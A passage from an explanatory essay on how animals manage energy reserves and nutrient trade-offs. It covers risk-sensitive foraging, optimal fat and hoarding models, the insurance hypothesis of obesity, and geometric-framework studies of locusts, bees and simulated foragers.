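This is a reasonable correction, but it makes the rule harder to test, because it permits almost any behaviour far from the threshold. It also fits the 1981 junco results poorly. On the negative budget, the birds very strongly preferred to gamble, even though gambling could make no difference to their survival. Kacelnik and Bateson had already complained that defenders of the theory could always blame a failed prediction on the choice of model.

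### Rival explanations

Kacelnik and El Mouden prefer to explain risk preferences as a side effect of memory. Their scalar utility theory builds on Weber's law, which says that errors in judging a quantity grow in proportion to its size. Suppose an animal has met a constant reward of 5 and a variable one of 3 or 7. Its memories of 3 vary less than its memories of 7, so its most typical memory of the variable option is close to 3. If the animal compares typical memories, it will choose the constant 5. This also explains why most animals prefer a variable delay to a fixed one with the same average, since the most typical memory of the variable delay is close to the shorter wait. The energy-budget rule does not explain this preference as generally.

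Lim and colleagues object that Weber's law doesn't require an animal to compare its most typical memories instead of averages. An animal that did so would also get less on average, because it would choose a constant 5 over an even chance of 4 or 8, which averages 6. The theory predicts that animals will avoid risk in amounts whatever their energy budget, but only 8 of the 35 studies consistently found this, slightly fewer than supported the energy-budget rule.

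Newer experiments add to this difficulty. Houston and Rosenström list 15 studies in which animals preferred an even chance of a large or small amount to a sure amount equal to the average. The animals included rats, pigeons, macaques, gorillas and humans. A simple convex penalty would not predict this preference either, unless the animals were near a lethal limit or some other threshold, which seems unlikely for most laboratory subjects. Bateson (2002) notes that even the number of options offered can affect whether an animal avoids risk.

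The two kinds of explanation could both be partly right. In a 2000 meta-analysis, Sharoni Shafir concluded that the energy budget determines which option an animal prefers, while the variability of the reward relative to its average determines how strong that preference is. Houston and Rosenström consider this and the other broad reviews of the data out of date. They call for a new review of all the experiments but do not attempt one, and they conclude that no simple general account, evolutionary or mechanistic, fits the evidence. They recommend studying the order of each animal's choices as well as the totals, which could show whether a hungry bird that gambles and wins then switches to the steady source, as it should if its aim is to survive the night.

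## Reserves and hoarding

A bird with enough fat to last the night does not need to take risks to find food at dusk. Unlike a margin above the setpoint, which covers error at a single moment, a reserve has to cover a run of bad days, during which the level keeps falling because the body keeps using energy.

### How many days to store

Suppose food fails on any given day with chance p, whatever happened the day before. An agent with a reserve of k days starves only if the next k + 1 days all fail, which has a probability of p^(k+1). If starvation costs 1,000 and each day of reserve costs 1 to carry, the expected cost is

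C(k) = 1000p^(k+1) + k

The kth day of reserve reduces the expected starvation penalty by 1000pᵏ(1 − p), so it is worth carrying when that reduction exceeds the carrying penalty of 1. At p = 0.3, the reduction is 1.70 for the fifth day and 0.51 for the sixth, so the best reserve is 5 days. At p = 0.5, the reduction is 1.95 for the eighth day and 0.98 for the ninth, so the best reserve is 8 days. The table gives the best reserve, in days, for other carrying penalties.

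| Cost of carrying one day's reserve | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 11 | 18 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The best reserve grows only with the logarithm of the penalty for starving. Raising the penalty from 1,000 to 10,000 increases the best reserve from 5 days to 7 at p = 0.3, and from 8 days to 12 at p = 0.5.

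Not knowing p can matter much more. Suppose an agent considers every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. The average is 0.5, but the chance that the next k + 1 days all fail is 1/(k + 2). This shrinks far more slowly than 0.5^(k+1) as k grows, because p might be close to 1. The best reserve is then 30 days.

### Hoarding without limit

With no penalty for carrying reserves, the expected penalty is 1000p^(k+1). Each extra day of reserve multiplies it by p, so a larger reserve is always slightly better and no finite reserve is best. A one-sided penalty on deficit therefore produces unlimited hoarding. At p = 0.5, the agent would use its hundredth day of reserve less than once in 10³⁰ tries, but it should still store that day's food if storing it carries no penalty.

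A very small penalty on reserves is enough to prevent unlimited hoarding. At one millionth per day of reserve, the best reserve at p = 0.3 is 16 days. But the penalty also has to keep rising as the reserve grows. Suppose it rises by 1 per day of reserve until it reaches 10, then stays there. At p = 0.3 the agent would still choose 5 days, with an expected total penalty of 5.73. At p = 0.7 it would hoard without limit, because the expected total penalty falls towards 10 as the reserve grows, while no reserve of 10 days or fewer brings it below 29.

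If excess is the dangerous side, the agent needs spare capacity to absorb more instead of a stock. A dehydrated camel lets its body cool to about 34°C at night, so it can absorb several degrees of heat the next day before it has to use water for sweating. The same model applies, with p as the chance of a hot day and k as the number of hot days the animal can absorb. If cooling down had no drawbacks, the camel should cool itself as far as it could.

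### The starvation-predation trade-off

A fatter animal needs more energy, moves less easily and injures itself more often. Lima (1986), in *Predation Risk and Unpredictable Feeding Conditions*, argued that predators keep small birds lean in winter. A fat bird can last longer when snow or ice covers its food, but it has to spend more time feeding, which exposes it to predators, and it is probably slower to escape an attack. Lima used simulations to explain why birds carry less fat than they could, and to predict that they should be heavier when food is unavailable more often or for longer, when the weather is colder, when predators are fewer and when food is more abundant.

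Both abundant and unreliable food can favor larger fat reserves. Abundant food lets a bird build up fat with less time exposed to predators, and unreliable food makes the fat more valuable. An experiment that only gives animals more food may therefore make them fatter without showing that they ignore uncertainty.

*The influence of the starvation–predation trade‐off on the relationship between ambient temperature* and body size puts the trade-off into a formula. If bad weather interrupts feeding at a rate φ, and an animal with reserves R uses energy at a rate c while resting, its reserves last for a time R/c. Its death rate is

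φ × S(R/c) + ραβ

where S(t) is the chance that an interruption lasts longer than t, ρ is the share of time the animal spends feeding, α is the rate of attacks during feeding and β is the chance that an attack kills it. More fat reduces the first term. On Lima's account, it increases ρ and β in the second.

At the best weight, predators should kill many more birds than starvation does. Similarly, in the simple reserve model, carrying the reserve accounts for 5 of the 5.73 units of penalty at p = 0.3. Few deaths from starvation would therefore be poor evidence that starvation hardly matters, because birds that carry enough reserve to protect themselves would rarely starve.

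Field evidence broadly supports the trade-off between starvation and predation. In Gosler, Greenwood and Perrins's *Predation risk and the cost of being fat*, British great tits since 1950 weighed less when sparrowhawks, their main predator, were more numerous. *Winter body mass and over-ocean flocking as components of danger management* describes similar falls in midwinter fat among shorebirds and forest birds as birds of prey recovered after the ban on the pesticide DDT. Food supplies and winter temperatures may have changed over the same decades, so these trends do not isolate the effect of predators. In *Beyond Circannual Fattening*, snowfinches are fattest in high winter, when food is scarce, but the researchers did not measure predation.

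It is also uncertain how strongly fat impairs a bird's escape from predators, and Lucas, Pravosudov and Zielinski (2001) described the evidence for this effect as equivocal. Predators can make fat more valuable if a bird that sees one has to hide and miss hours of feeding.

The burden of carrying extra weight may also explain why some kinds of mammal store more fat than others. The University of Bristol's *Why bats, rats and cats store different amounts of fat* summarizes a model by Andrew Higginson, John McNamara and Alasdair Houston. Extra weight is hard for bats to carry because they fly. It is easier for carnivores than for rodents, because carnivores spend much of their time resting and rodents are more active.

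### One best weight or a range

The biologist John Speakman offered an evolutionary reason why the body might correct its weight only below a lower limit or above an upper one. In his dual intervention point model, the risk of starvation sets the lower limit, the risk of predation sets the upper one, and weights between them carry no penalty.

*Obesity*, a review of evolutionary explanations, sets out Speakman's two mathematical arguments for a band. First, a tightly controlled setpoint would evolve only if small changes in fat had unrealistically large effects on mortality. With more realistic effects, the falling risk of starvation and the rising risk of predation roughly cancel over a wide range of weights. Similarly, in the simple reserve model at p = 0.5, any reserve from 7 to 10 days has an expected cost within 10% of the minimum. Second, the dangers of starvation and predation vary,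 so natural selection doesn't favour a single weight.

*Fatness and fitness* objects that an animal should not be indifferent to its weight within the band. Its fat today affects its fat tomorrow, so a weight near the lower limit is riskier than one further away, even if both are equally safe today. The animal should therefore have a single setpoint that minimizes its total risk of death, including future risk. Two limits would make sense if responding itself carried a penalty. A shop that pays a fixed charge for each delivery does best to let its stock run down and then order a large batch, and an animal might likewise wait before starting a correction.

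The logic of this objection seems right, although with a flat bottom, natural selection would still only weakly favour the best weight over nearby weights. The second argument is less convincing for animals that can adjust. If the dangers change, an animal does better to move its setpoint than to ignore its weight, and small birds can change their weight within days.

Speakman revised the model in 2018, according to *Understanding the contemporary high obesity rate from an evolutionary genetic perspective*. In the new version, disease rather than starvation sets the lower limit, since a sick animal is less able to hunt. Speakman also pointed out that glycogen, a carbohydrate stored in the liver and muscles, and food in the gut can cover short periods without eating, with no change in fat. How the body stays below the upper limit is still unknown, according to *The dual hypothesis of homeostatic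 body weight regulation*.

### The insurance hypothesis

If fat is insurance against a shortage, animals should store more of it when food becomes less certain. Nettle, Andrews and Bateson called this the insurance hypothesis in *Food insecurity as a driver of obesity in humans* (2016) and proposed it as a partial explanation of human obesity.

Nettle and colleagues' model has a strongly asymmetric survival curve. An animal uses 1 unit of energy per period and can eat up to 10 when it finds food. It cannot starve with 2 units in reserve, has a 50% chance of starving with 1, and is certain to starve with none. Each extra unit of weight raises its chance of dying from other causes by only 1%. They worked backwards through 100 periods to find how much the animal should eat at each level of reserves. If food never fails, it should start eating when its reserves fall to 2 units. If food fails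 20% of the time, it should start at 4 units, and if food fails 60% of the time, at 7.

When danger rises more steeply with extra weight, the animal's best reserve is smaller and changes less as food becomes less reliable. Likewise, in the simple reserve model, raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 3 days to the best reserve when the carrying penalty is 1 per day, but only 1 day when the penalty is 100.

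### Tests on birds

In 1990, Jan Ekman and Mikael Hake gave captive greenfinches either unlimited food or the same total amount at unpredictable times of day. Ten of the eleven birds gained weight on the unpredictable schedule, and the leanest responded most. In willow tits and starlings, subordinate birds, which others can push away from food, carried more fat than dominant ones and lost weight when experimenters removed the dominant birds.

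*Exposure to food insecurity increases energy storage and reduces somatic maintenance* (Andrews, Zuidersma and colleagues, 2021) reports a 19-week study of 69 young starlings. Some always had food, while others lost access to it for an unpredictable five hours on five days a week. By the last week, the second group had gained about 2.7% in weight relative to the first, even though they ate slightly less in total. They also regrew a plucked feather more slowly, and their telomeres, the protective caps on chromosomes, shortened faster. The birds seem to have stored extra fat by using less energy to maintain their bodies.

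*Food insecurity increases energetic efficiency, not food consumption* describes an experiment in which starlings pecked a key for food. When pecks became less likely to produce food, the birds pecked more often but ate about 13% less, and still gained weight. An agent can therefore build up a reserve by using less energy as well as by consuming more, so its intake alone does not show whether it is building one.

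*Food insecurity as a cause of adiposity* (Bateson and Pepper, 2023) also collects results against the hypothesis. Zebra finches did not gain weight when food became unpredictable. Starlings gained weight when food was unavailable for an unpredictable 29% of their feeding time each day, but lost weight when it was unavailable for 40%. The starlings that lost weight may have wanted a larger reserve but been unable to build one. If that explanation is allowed, any weight loss would be hard to count against the hypothesis.

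A better test is to restore plentiful food and measure how much weight the animals gain. In one experiment, female rats ate meals of unpredictable size and number for 12 weeks, while others ate the same average amount at regular meals. When both groups were then given unlimited food, the rats that had been fed unpredictably gained more weight, as one would expect if they had been held below their target weight.

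It remains unclear whether animals carry larger reserves because they are uncertain about food or merely because its supply is irregular. The distinction matters because an animal that knows food will be missing for exactly two days needs only two days' reserve. Starlings that lost access to food for four hours at random times gained no more weight than starlings that lost it at predictable times. *Ability to predict irregular periods of food depriviation improves body-weight regulation* compared starlings that could learn a warning cue with starlings that had none. The birds without a cue were heavier on average after the researchers allowed for how recently each had gone without food, but they did not gain weight faster over the 32 days. The researchers weighed them only every three or four days, so they may have missed a difference.

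Together, the starling experiments are good evidence that an unreliable food supply raises the weight a bird defends. But the gains are only about 3%, and Bateson and Pepper caution that they are not a model of obesity.

### Tests on humans

Nettle and colleagues combined 125 studies that compared people's body weight with their answers to questions such as whether they worried that food would run out. An odds ratio of 1 means that people with insecure access to food are as likely to be heavy as people with secure access.

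| Group | Odds ratio for high body weight | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 1.21 | 1.14–1.29 |
| Women in high-income countries | 1.52 | 1.34–1.73 |
| Men in high-income countries | 1.03 | 0.95–1.11 |
| Children in high-income countries | 1.11 | 1.01–1.24 |

In low- and middle-income countries, the average association was close to zero. A test suggested that studies with positive results were more likely to be published. Correcting for this reduced the overall odds ratio to about 1.13, which was still significantly above 1.

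The insurance hypothesis alone does not predict these differences. Nettle and colleagues suggested that extra weight may have been more dangerous for men in the past, because they ranged more widely and fought more. If so, their model predicts that men should be leaner and less responsive to uncertainty. But a danger great enough to make men completely unresponsive would also make them extremely lean, and men's weight has risen worldwide as steeply as women's. Nettle and colleagues conceded that something other than food insecurity must be responsible, and that it could affect women too.

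Their explanation for poorer countries is more persuasive. When they limited how much energy an animal could take in at one time, the animal aimed for a larger reserve but often failed to build it. The reliability of food then explained only 20% of the variation in reserves, compared with 77% without the limit. A survey in Trinidad and Tobago fits this account. People with insecure access to food were no heavier than others, but they were more likely to say they were trying to gain weight.

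Several researchers published objections alongside the review. In *Expanding the insurance hypothesis of obesity with physiological cues*, Blackwell (2017) pointed out that a need for insurance cannot explain fat beyond the amount useful as insurance. He suggested that stress, which once signalled a coming shortage, now occurs where food is plentiful and leads the body to store too much.

Joseph Boden and Geraldine McLeod pointed out that most of the studies measured food insecurity and weight at the same time, so obesity might make people feel less secure about food. Adjusting for income and similar factors barely changed the association, which Nettle and colleagues took as a sign that poverty does not explain it. Boden and McLeod thought the adjustments may have been inadequate.

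Eyal Ert and Amir Heiman argued that uncertainty might simply make people favour immediate rewards. Eating now because the future is doubtful could add as much weight as eating now to prepare for it. Nettle, Andrews and Bateson agreed in their reply, *Adaptive principles of weight regulation* (2017), that the evidence was "equivocal and only partially supportive".

Later studies have not settled the question. *Exploring food insecurity and obesity in Dutch disadvantaged neighborhoods* found an association between the two that lost statistical significance after adjustment, although its estimated size was similar. It also cites a newer meta-analysis in which food insecurity raised the risk of obesity, but not of overweight, among adults in high-income countries. *The Direct and Moderating Effect of Food Insecurity on Obesity*, a study from an upper-middle-income country, found a higher risk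 of obesity under severe insecurity and no significant difference between the sexes. Both the country's income level and the lack of a significant sex difference are inconsistent with the earlier pattern.

No experiment has exposed people to the full experience of food insecurity and measured their weight. The closest studies fixed total energy intake for two weeks while participants ate either six meals a day or a number that varied between three and nine. Irregular meals reduced the energy participants burned digesting food, but did not cause significant weight gain in that time. This effect could add weight if it lasted, much as in the starlings. Food-insecure women in rich countries generally report eating no more in total than other women, although people often under-report what they eat.

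A synthesis of 178 studies found that animals with a secure food supply generally gained fat. *Understanding the contemporary high obesity rate* cites this synthesis as a challenge to Nettle and colleagues. The finding contradicts the insurance hypothesis if the animals' food became more reliable without becoming easier to get. If food also became more abundant, Lima's model could predict the same gain.

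### Stores outside the body

All these limits apply to fat. The woman whose body works best with 40 litres of water can fill her cellar with bottled water and stay at her setpoint, because x measures only the water inside her. However steeply the penalty rises with x, it doesn't limit how much she keeps in the cellar. If storage were free and the water never went bad, she would have the same reason to hoard without limit as an agent with a one-sided penalty.

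Tits, titmice and chickadees offer a natural comparison because they are a fairly uniform family of small birds in which some species hoard food to survive winter and others do not. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* explains that these birds weigh 8 to 20 grams, lose heat quickly and face long nights when food is scarce. Brodin (2000), in *Why do hoarding birds gain fat in winter in the wrong way?*, used a model to show that hoarders can carry less fat than non-hoarders because they store energy outside their bodies. Hoarders can also stay light for most of the day and put on fat late in the afternoon by retrieving hidden food.

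In the reserve model, suppose a bird already has the fat it needs for the night, and the penalty for storing an extra day's food is 0.01 if it hides the food and 1 if it carries it as fat. At p = 0.3, the bird should hide 9 days' food, whereas without caches it should carry 5 days' worth as extra fat. Hidden food doesn't add to the bird's weight, so an observer who knew only its weight might think it was badly prepared for a shortage. The calculation assumes that the bird can always reach its caches. If deep snow might block them, the bird should keep more of its reserve as fat.

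Hiding food takes time, and the food may rot or another animal may steal it. Rot and theft can limit the size of a store without reducing the urge to add to it. If a bird hides two days' food every day and loses a tenth of its store each day, the store will level off at about 20 days' food. The bird would still be hiding as much each day as when it started, though the steady store might look like evidence of a setpoint for hidden food. An experimenter could test for a setpoint by protecting the caches from loss and seeing whether the bird stopped hiding food or the store kept growing.

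Homeostatic reinforcement learning also has trouble explaining why a bird at its setpoint hoards food. Hiding a seed does not change the bird's internal state, so it brings no immediate reward. The bird could learn to value hiding because it leads to a meal later, but with a discount factor of 0.9 per day, a meal 30 days away is worth only about 4% of a meal now. A small amount of effort could outweigh that. A bird that hides food in autumn for the winter therefore probably has a separate drive to hide food or discounts the future much less steeply.

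## Over-consumption when several drives share one food

Drinking water relieves thirst and changes little else, but most foods supply several nutrients together. If an animal is short of protein and the only food within reach is mostly carbohydrate, it can't make up the shortage without eating too much carbohydrate. It has to trade the protein deficit against the carbohydrate surplus.

Suppose an animal needs 10 units of protein and 20 of carbohydrate a day, and each portion of its only food supplies 1 unit of protein and 4 of carbohydrate. After q portions, its deviations are q − 10 for protein and 4q − 20 for carbohydrate, which add up to 5q − 30. At 6 portions, the animal is 4 units short of protein and 4 units over on carbohydrate, so the sum is zero. If its drive were this sum, it would have no drive, because the carbohydrate surplus would cancel the protein shortage even though carbohydrate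 cannot build muscle.

The agent therefore has to turn each deviation into a penalty before adding, as the drive function of Keramati and Gutkin does. Penalties are never negative, so one cannot cancel another. Let a be the weight on a protein deficit and b the weight on a carbohydrate excess. Between 5 and 10 portions, the total squared penalty is

a(10 − q)² + b(4q − 20)²

A little more food lowers the protein penalty and raises the carbohydrate penalty. The two effects balance at

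q = (10a + 80b)/(a + 16b)

| Deficit weight : excess weight | Portions | Protein (target 10) | Carbohydrate (target 20) | Carbohydrate above target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.1 | 0.6% |
| 1 : 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 21.2 | 6% |
| 10 : 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 27.7 | 38% |
| 100 : 1 | 9.3 | 9.3 | 37.2 | 86% |
| Excess ignored | 10 | 10 | 40 | 100% |

Even an agent that weights excess and deficit equally eats slightly too much carbohydrate. One that ignores excess keeps eating until it has enough protein, by which time it has eaten twice the carbohydrate it needs. One that weights excess more heavily than deficit (top row) stops almost as soon as it reaches its carbohydrate target and gets only half the protein it needs.

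The result also depends on the units. If the agent measures each deviation as a percentage of its target, equal weights give 6 portions instead of 5.3. With two nutrients, changing the units can change their relative weights, so "equal penalties" means little unless the units are specified.

An observer who saw the animal eat 6.9 portions could also explain it in two ways. Perhaps the animal minds any deficit ten times as much as any excess, or perhaps it minds protein ten times as much as carbohydrate, in both directions. A food that is too rich in protein separates the two explanations. Suppose a portion supplies 1 unit of each nutrient:

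| Penalty (squared) | Portions of the high-carbohydrate food | Portions of the high-protein food |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.3 | 15 |
| Any deficit weighted 10 times | 6.9 | 19.1 |
| Protein weighted 10 times | 6.9 | 10.9 |
| Any excess weighted 10 times | 5.0 | 10.9 |

No two rows match on both foods, so a researcher needs to test an animal on foods that are unbalanced in opposite directions to learn whether it penalizes excess and deficit unequally.

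### Three rules of compromise

Stephen Simpson and David Raubenheimer built a method around such tests, which they call the geometric framework for nutrition. *The nature of nutrition* (2012) describes it as a graph with one axis for each nutrient. The animal's best intake is a point, the intake target. A food is a straight line from the origin, because eating more of it adds nutrients in a fixed ratio. They call this line a nutritional rail, since the animal moves along it as it eats.

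If an animal has two foods whose rails lie on either side of the target, it can reach the target by mixing them, and researchers use this to find out where the target is. To study compromise, they instead give each group of animals a single unbalanced food and record where on its rail the group stops. The stopping points together form an intake array, and its shape shows the animal's rule of compromise. Archer, Fähnle and colleagues (2021), in *Complex relationship between amino acids, fitness and food intake in Bombus terrestris*, set out three standard rules:

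- Closest distance: the animal stops at the point on the rail nearest the target. On the high-carbohydrate food in the example, this is 5.3 portions.
- Equal distance: it stops when its surplus of one nutrient equals its shortage of the other, at 6 portions.
- No interaction: it regulates one nutrient and ignores the other. It eats 5 portions if it regulates carbohydrate and 10 if it regulates protein.

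The closest-distance rule is the same as minimizing the sum of equally weighted squared penalties. The equal-distance rule is the same as making the signed deviations sum to zero, which keeps total intake at 30 units whatever the food. This rule makes sense if the animal can use either nutrient in place of the other, for instance by burning surplus protein as fuel.

### Inferring costs from the shape

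Simpson, Sibly and colleagues (2004), in *Optimal foraging when regulating intake of multiple nutrients*, related the shape of an array to the penalties for eating too much or too little of each nutrient. Richard Sibly had argued for the quadratic penalty with David McFarland in the 1970s. The 2004 paper describes the loss of fitness around the target with a Taylor series, which allows the penalty for excess to be smaller or larger than the penalty for deficit and allows the penalties for different nutrients to interact. If the penalties are quadratic and symmetric, the array is a smooth arc. If the penalty is smaller for excess than for deficit, the array has a corner at the target and opens outwards from it.

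In the worked example, the corner comes from weighting deficit and excess unequally. With equal weights, on foods slightly richer in carbohydrate than the target protein-to-carbohydrate ratio of 1 to 2, the animal accepts half a unit of surplus carbohydrate for each unit of missing protein. On foods slightly too rich in protein, it accepts half a unit of missing carbohydrate for each unit of surplus protein. The slope is the same on both sides, so the array passes smoothly through the target. With a deficit weight of 10, these figures become 5 and 0.05, and the array turns sharply at the target. If excess has the greater weight, the two figures swap and the corner points the other way.

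Weighting protein ten times as heavily in both directions gives 5 on both sides, so the array is steeper but has no corner. Under squared penalties, then, a tilt can reflect a difference between nutrients or just the units, and only a corner indicates that the animal treats excess and deficit differently.

### Locusts, moths and flies

In *Nutrigonometry IV*, Morimoto (2023) developed a way to measure how far an array departs from the closest-distance rule. Under that rule, all the stopping points lie on a circle whose diameter runs from the origin to the target. By Thales' theorem, lines from any such point to the two ends of the diameter meet at 90°. The angle is smaller than 90° if the animal ate more than the rule predicts and larger if it ate less.

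Morimoto applied the method to published data on two locusts and two moths, each pair with one diet specialist and one generalist. The table gives the difference from 90°.

| Protein : carbohydrate in the food | Migratory locust (specialist) | Desert locust (generalist) | African armyworm moth (specialist) | Cotton leafworm moth (generalist) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 5 | +3 | −24 | −42 | −23 |
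| 1 : 2 | +6 | −18 | −36 | −10 |
| 1 : 1 | +8 | +7 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 : 1 | +1 | −23 | −6 | −13 |
| 5 : 1 | −10 | −31 | −8 | −30 |

The migratory locust stayed within 10° of the closest-distance rule on every food, although three of its five deviations were too large to be chance. The desert locust overate on unbalanced foods of both kinds, as an animal would if it minded deficit more than excess. If its target is equal parts of protein and carbohydrate, its angles correspond to a deficit weight roughly two to five times the excess weight. A single ratio of deficit weight to excess weight can't describe the armyworm, which accepted a large surplus of carbohydrate to get protein but ate roughly what the closest-distance rule predicts when protein was in surplus.

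However, the desert locusts may have been regulating their total intake instead of penalizing deficit more heavily. For a target of equal parts, the equal-distance rule predicts differences of −34° on the two most unbalanced foods and −18° on the 1 : 2 and 2 : 1 foods. The locusts came fairly close to these values, except on the food richest in carbohydrate.

Fruit flies departed from the closest-distance rule in the opposite direction, eating less than it predicts. Given only carbohydrate, they stopped at roughly three-quarters of their carbohydrate target, a deviation of 44° from the rule. This is a problem for any model that adds a separate penalty for each nutrient. Because a food without protein can't relieve a protein shortage, such a model predicts that the flies will eat until they reach their carbohydrate target, whatever the weights. Flies without protein may lay fewer eggs and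 so need less energy, which would lower their target.

### Bees that eat themselves to death

Paoli, Donley and colleagues (2014), in *Nutritional balance of essential amino acids and carbohydrates*, used the corner of the array to locate the target in honeybees. They kept workers in boxes of 20, ten boxes to a diet. Every diet was a sugar solution of the same strength that also contained essential amino acids, the components of protein that bees must get from food. The ratio of amino acid to sugar molecules ranged from 1:750 to 1:5. They placed the target at 1:50 for young workers and 1:250 for the older workers that forage.

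Foragers took in about the same amount of sugar on every diet, but their amino acid intake rose with the amino acid concentration. On the richest diet, they got fifty times as much amino acid per unit of sugar as their estimated target. This killed many of them, raising their risk of dying to about eight times that on sugar alone. For young workers in their second week, the risk was about six times as high. Paoli and colleagues found no such harm from diets of pure sugar. The bees thus overate the nutrient that harmed them in excess, in keeping with Bertrand's rule.

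Paoli and colleagues concluded that the bees minded deficits more than excesses. This is plausible, because a bee that drank less to avoid the amino acids would have gone short of the sugar it needs to survive. But the solutions were all equally sweet, and the foragers drank about the same volume of each, as they would have if they regulated only sugar and ignored amino acids. Foragers normally eat little but honey and nectar, which contain few amino acids, so they may never have evolved a drive to avoid a surplus. If so, their behaviour would show no penalty for excess amino acids, even though an excess can kill them.

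The evidence for a corner in young bees is also mixed. In one test, the total volume they drank of the 1 : 50 diet differed from that of every other diet, but in another, daily volume did not differ significantly between diets. Paoli and colleagues also placed the target where the array seemed to turn, so the array can't be used to confirm that it turns at the target. They could have located the target independently by letting some bees choose between two foods.

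The harm from excess also varied. When Paoli and colleagues exposed young workers to synthetic queen pheromone, which tends to keep them working as nurses, the richest diet raised their risk of death only from the eleventh day.

Archer and colleagues had less success identifying a rule for bumblebees. They fed groups of five bees one of seven diets for a week and fitted a straight line to the array. In their units, a slope of −1 indicates the equal-distance rule and a slope of 0 indicates regulation of sugar alone. The slopes were −1.68 for an amino acid mixture like that in pollen and −0.13 for a mixture of equal parts, each with a standard error of 1.05, so neither differed significantly from −1 or 0. The two rules were hard to distinguish because even the richest diet had only one amino acid molecule for every ten of sugar. Under the equal-distance rule, bees on that diet would have eaten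 only about 9% less sugar than bees on sugar alone.

### One symmetric penalty, three rules

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, produced all three rules of compromise in simulated animals that shared the same symmetric penalty. Each animal was a four-legged robot with eight joints, living in a physics simulator with ten red and ten blue food balls. Its drive was the sum of the squared deviations of two invented nutrients from their setpoints, and it died if either nutrient went more than 1 unit above or below its setpoint. Each red ball added 0.1 units of one nutrient, and each blue ball added 0.1 units of the other. The animals learned to walk and forage using a reward based on the reduction in drive, minus a small penalty for effort and poor posture.

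Yoshida and colleagues varied only the metabolism:

- If the body stored the two nutrients separately and used both up at a steady rate, the animals followed the closest-distance rule.
- If the body converted any surplus of one nutrient to fill a shortage of the other, they followed the equal-distance rule. An animal at −0.3 and +0.2, for example, would move at once to −0.1 and 0.
- If the body held one nutrient constant and discarded any surplus of it, they followed the no-interaction rule.

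After training, they tested the animals on one mixed food at a time, as in experiments on insects, without further learning. An intake array records how much an animal swallows, but the penalty depends on the level in its body. An animal that discards or converts a surplus can therefore eat far more than its target without ever having an excess (a positive x). According to Paoli and colleagues, for example, real locusts excrete more amino acids on high-protein diets.

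In a second experiment, Yoshida and colleagues kept separate storage but weighted the blue nutrient up to 16 times as heavily as the red. As the ratio rose, the animals' intake moved from the closest-distance rule towards the no-interaction rule. Unequal motivation and a difference in metabolism can therefore lead to much the same behaviour. The weights differed between nutrients but not between excess and deficit, so the simulations do not test an asymmetric penalty. They also omit foods on which fewer than 10 of the 20 test animals survived, so some of the hardest compromises are missing.

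Animals with separate storage also ate more than the closest-distance rule predicts when foods were very rich in the red nutrient. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that this was a habit from training, where the animals had learned to collect blue balls whenever they were short of blue. They kept collecting these balls in the test, although the balls now contained mostly red. The penalty for excess and deficit was symmetric, even though this overeating could be mistaken for tolerance of excess.

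### What an array cannot reveal

In the worked example, at least four different animals would eat exactly 6 portions of the high-carbohydrate food:

- one whose body converts surplus carbohydrate to cover a shortage of protein
- one that counts only its larger deviation, in whichever direction
- one with squared penalties and a deficit weight four times its excess weight
- one with equal squared penalties on percentages of each target

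Only the third animal has an asymmetric penalty. It would eat 18 portions of the high-protein food, and the animal that counts percentages would eat 12, so testing a second food identifies both. The animal that converts its surplus and the animal that counts only its larger deviation would both eat 15. They would also eat equal amounts of any other single food, so no experiment with single foods can separate them.

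A choice test afterwards could distinguish an animal that has converted its surplus from one that has only tolerated its deviations. The first is now at its target and has no reason to prefer either nutrient. The second is still short of protein, so it should choose a protein-rich food.

What an animal expects to eat next also affects how much surplus it accepts. *Evolving Nutritional Strategies in the Presence of Competition* (Senior, Charleston and colleagues, 2015) simulated the evolution of tolerance, meaning how long an animal stays on an unbalanced food before looking for another, over 1,000 generations. Fitness depended only on distance from the target, so equal excesses and deficits carried the same penalty. When two unbalanced foods could correct each other, strong competition favoured high tolerance, because animals that left often lost time trying to get back to food. When the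 only alternative to a balanced food was a severely unbalanced one, competition favoured low tolerance, because nothing could correct the imbalance later. Similarly, generalists such as the desert locust may accept a surplus because their next meal is likely to be unbalanced in the opposite direction.

The most direct solution is to measure the harm itself. In *Optimal foraging for specific nutrients in predatory beetles*, Jensen, Mayntz and colleagues restricted female ground beetles to diets with different proportions of fat and protein and counted their eggs. Egg production peaked at a particular intake of both nutrients, and beetles that could choose between two foods selected that intake. Beetles on unbalanced diets traded off excess against deficit in the way that produced the most eggs possible on those diets. This match between behaviour and a measured reproductive penalty is much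 stronger evidence than an array alone, although it leaves out effects on survival.

### Protein leverage in humans

Simpson and Raubenheimer proposed in 2005 that a compromise of this kind contributes to human obesity. According to their protein leverage hypothesis, humans have a dominant appetite for protein, and they eat too much carbohydrate and fat because the share of protein in their diet has fallen in recent decades. Simpson and Raubenheimer estimated that protein fell from 14% to 12.5% of the energy in the American diet between 1961 and 2000. To keep eating the same amount of protein, someone would have had to eat 12% more energy in total, and 14% more from carbohydrate and fat.

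Alison Gosby and colleagues tested the hypothesis in 2011 with 22 lean volunteers, who spent four days on each of three menus that were similar in taste and variety but had 10%, 15% or 25% of their energy from protein. The volunteers ate 12% more energy on the 10% menu than on the 15% menu, but did not eat significantly less on the 25% menu. They would have had to eat 50% more on the 10% menu to get the same amount of protein as on the 15% menu, so leverage was partial and their protein intake fell by about a quarter. In a 2013 trial by Eveline Martens and colleagues, 79 people spent 12 days on each of three diets. They ate less when protein supplied 30% of the energy than when it supplied 15%, but no more when it supplied 5%. The trials therefore disagree about low-protein diets, which are the ones that matter for obesity.

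If we take intake on Gosby's 15% menu as the target and assume squared penalties, we can calculate the weights that would make people eat 12% more on the 10% menu. A protein deficit would need about 37 times the weight of an excess of other energy if both are measured in kilocalories, but only about 1.2 times if each is measured as a percentage of its target. Both weightings describe the same behaviour, so the trial doesn't show that people have a strongly asymmetric penalty.

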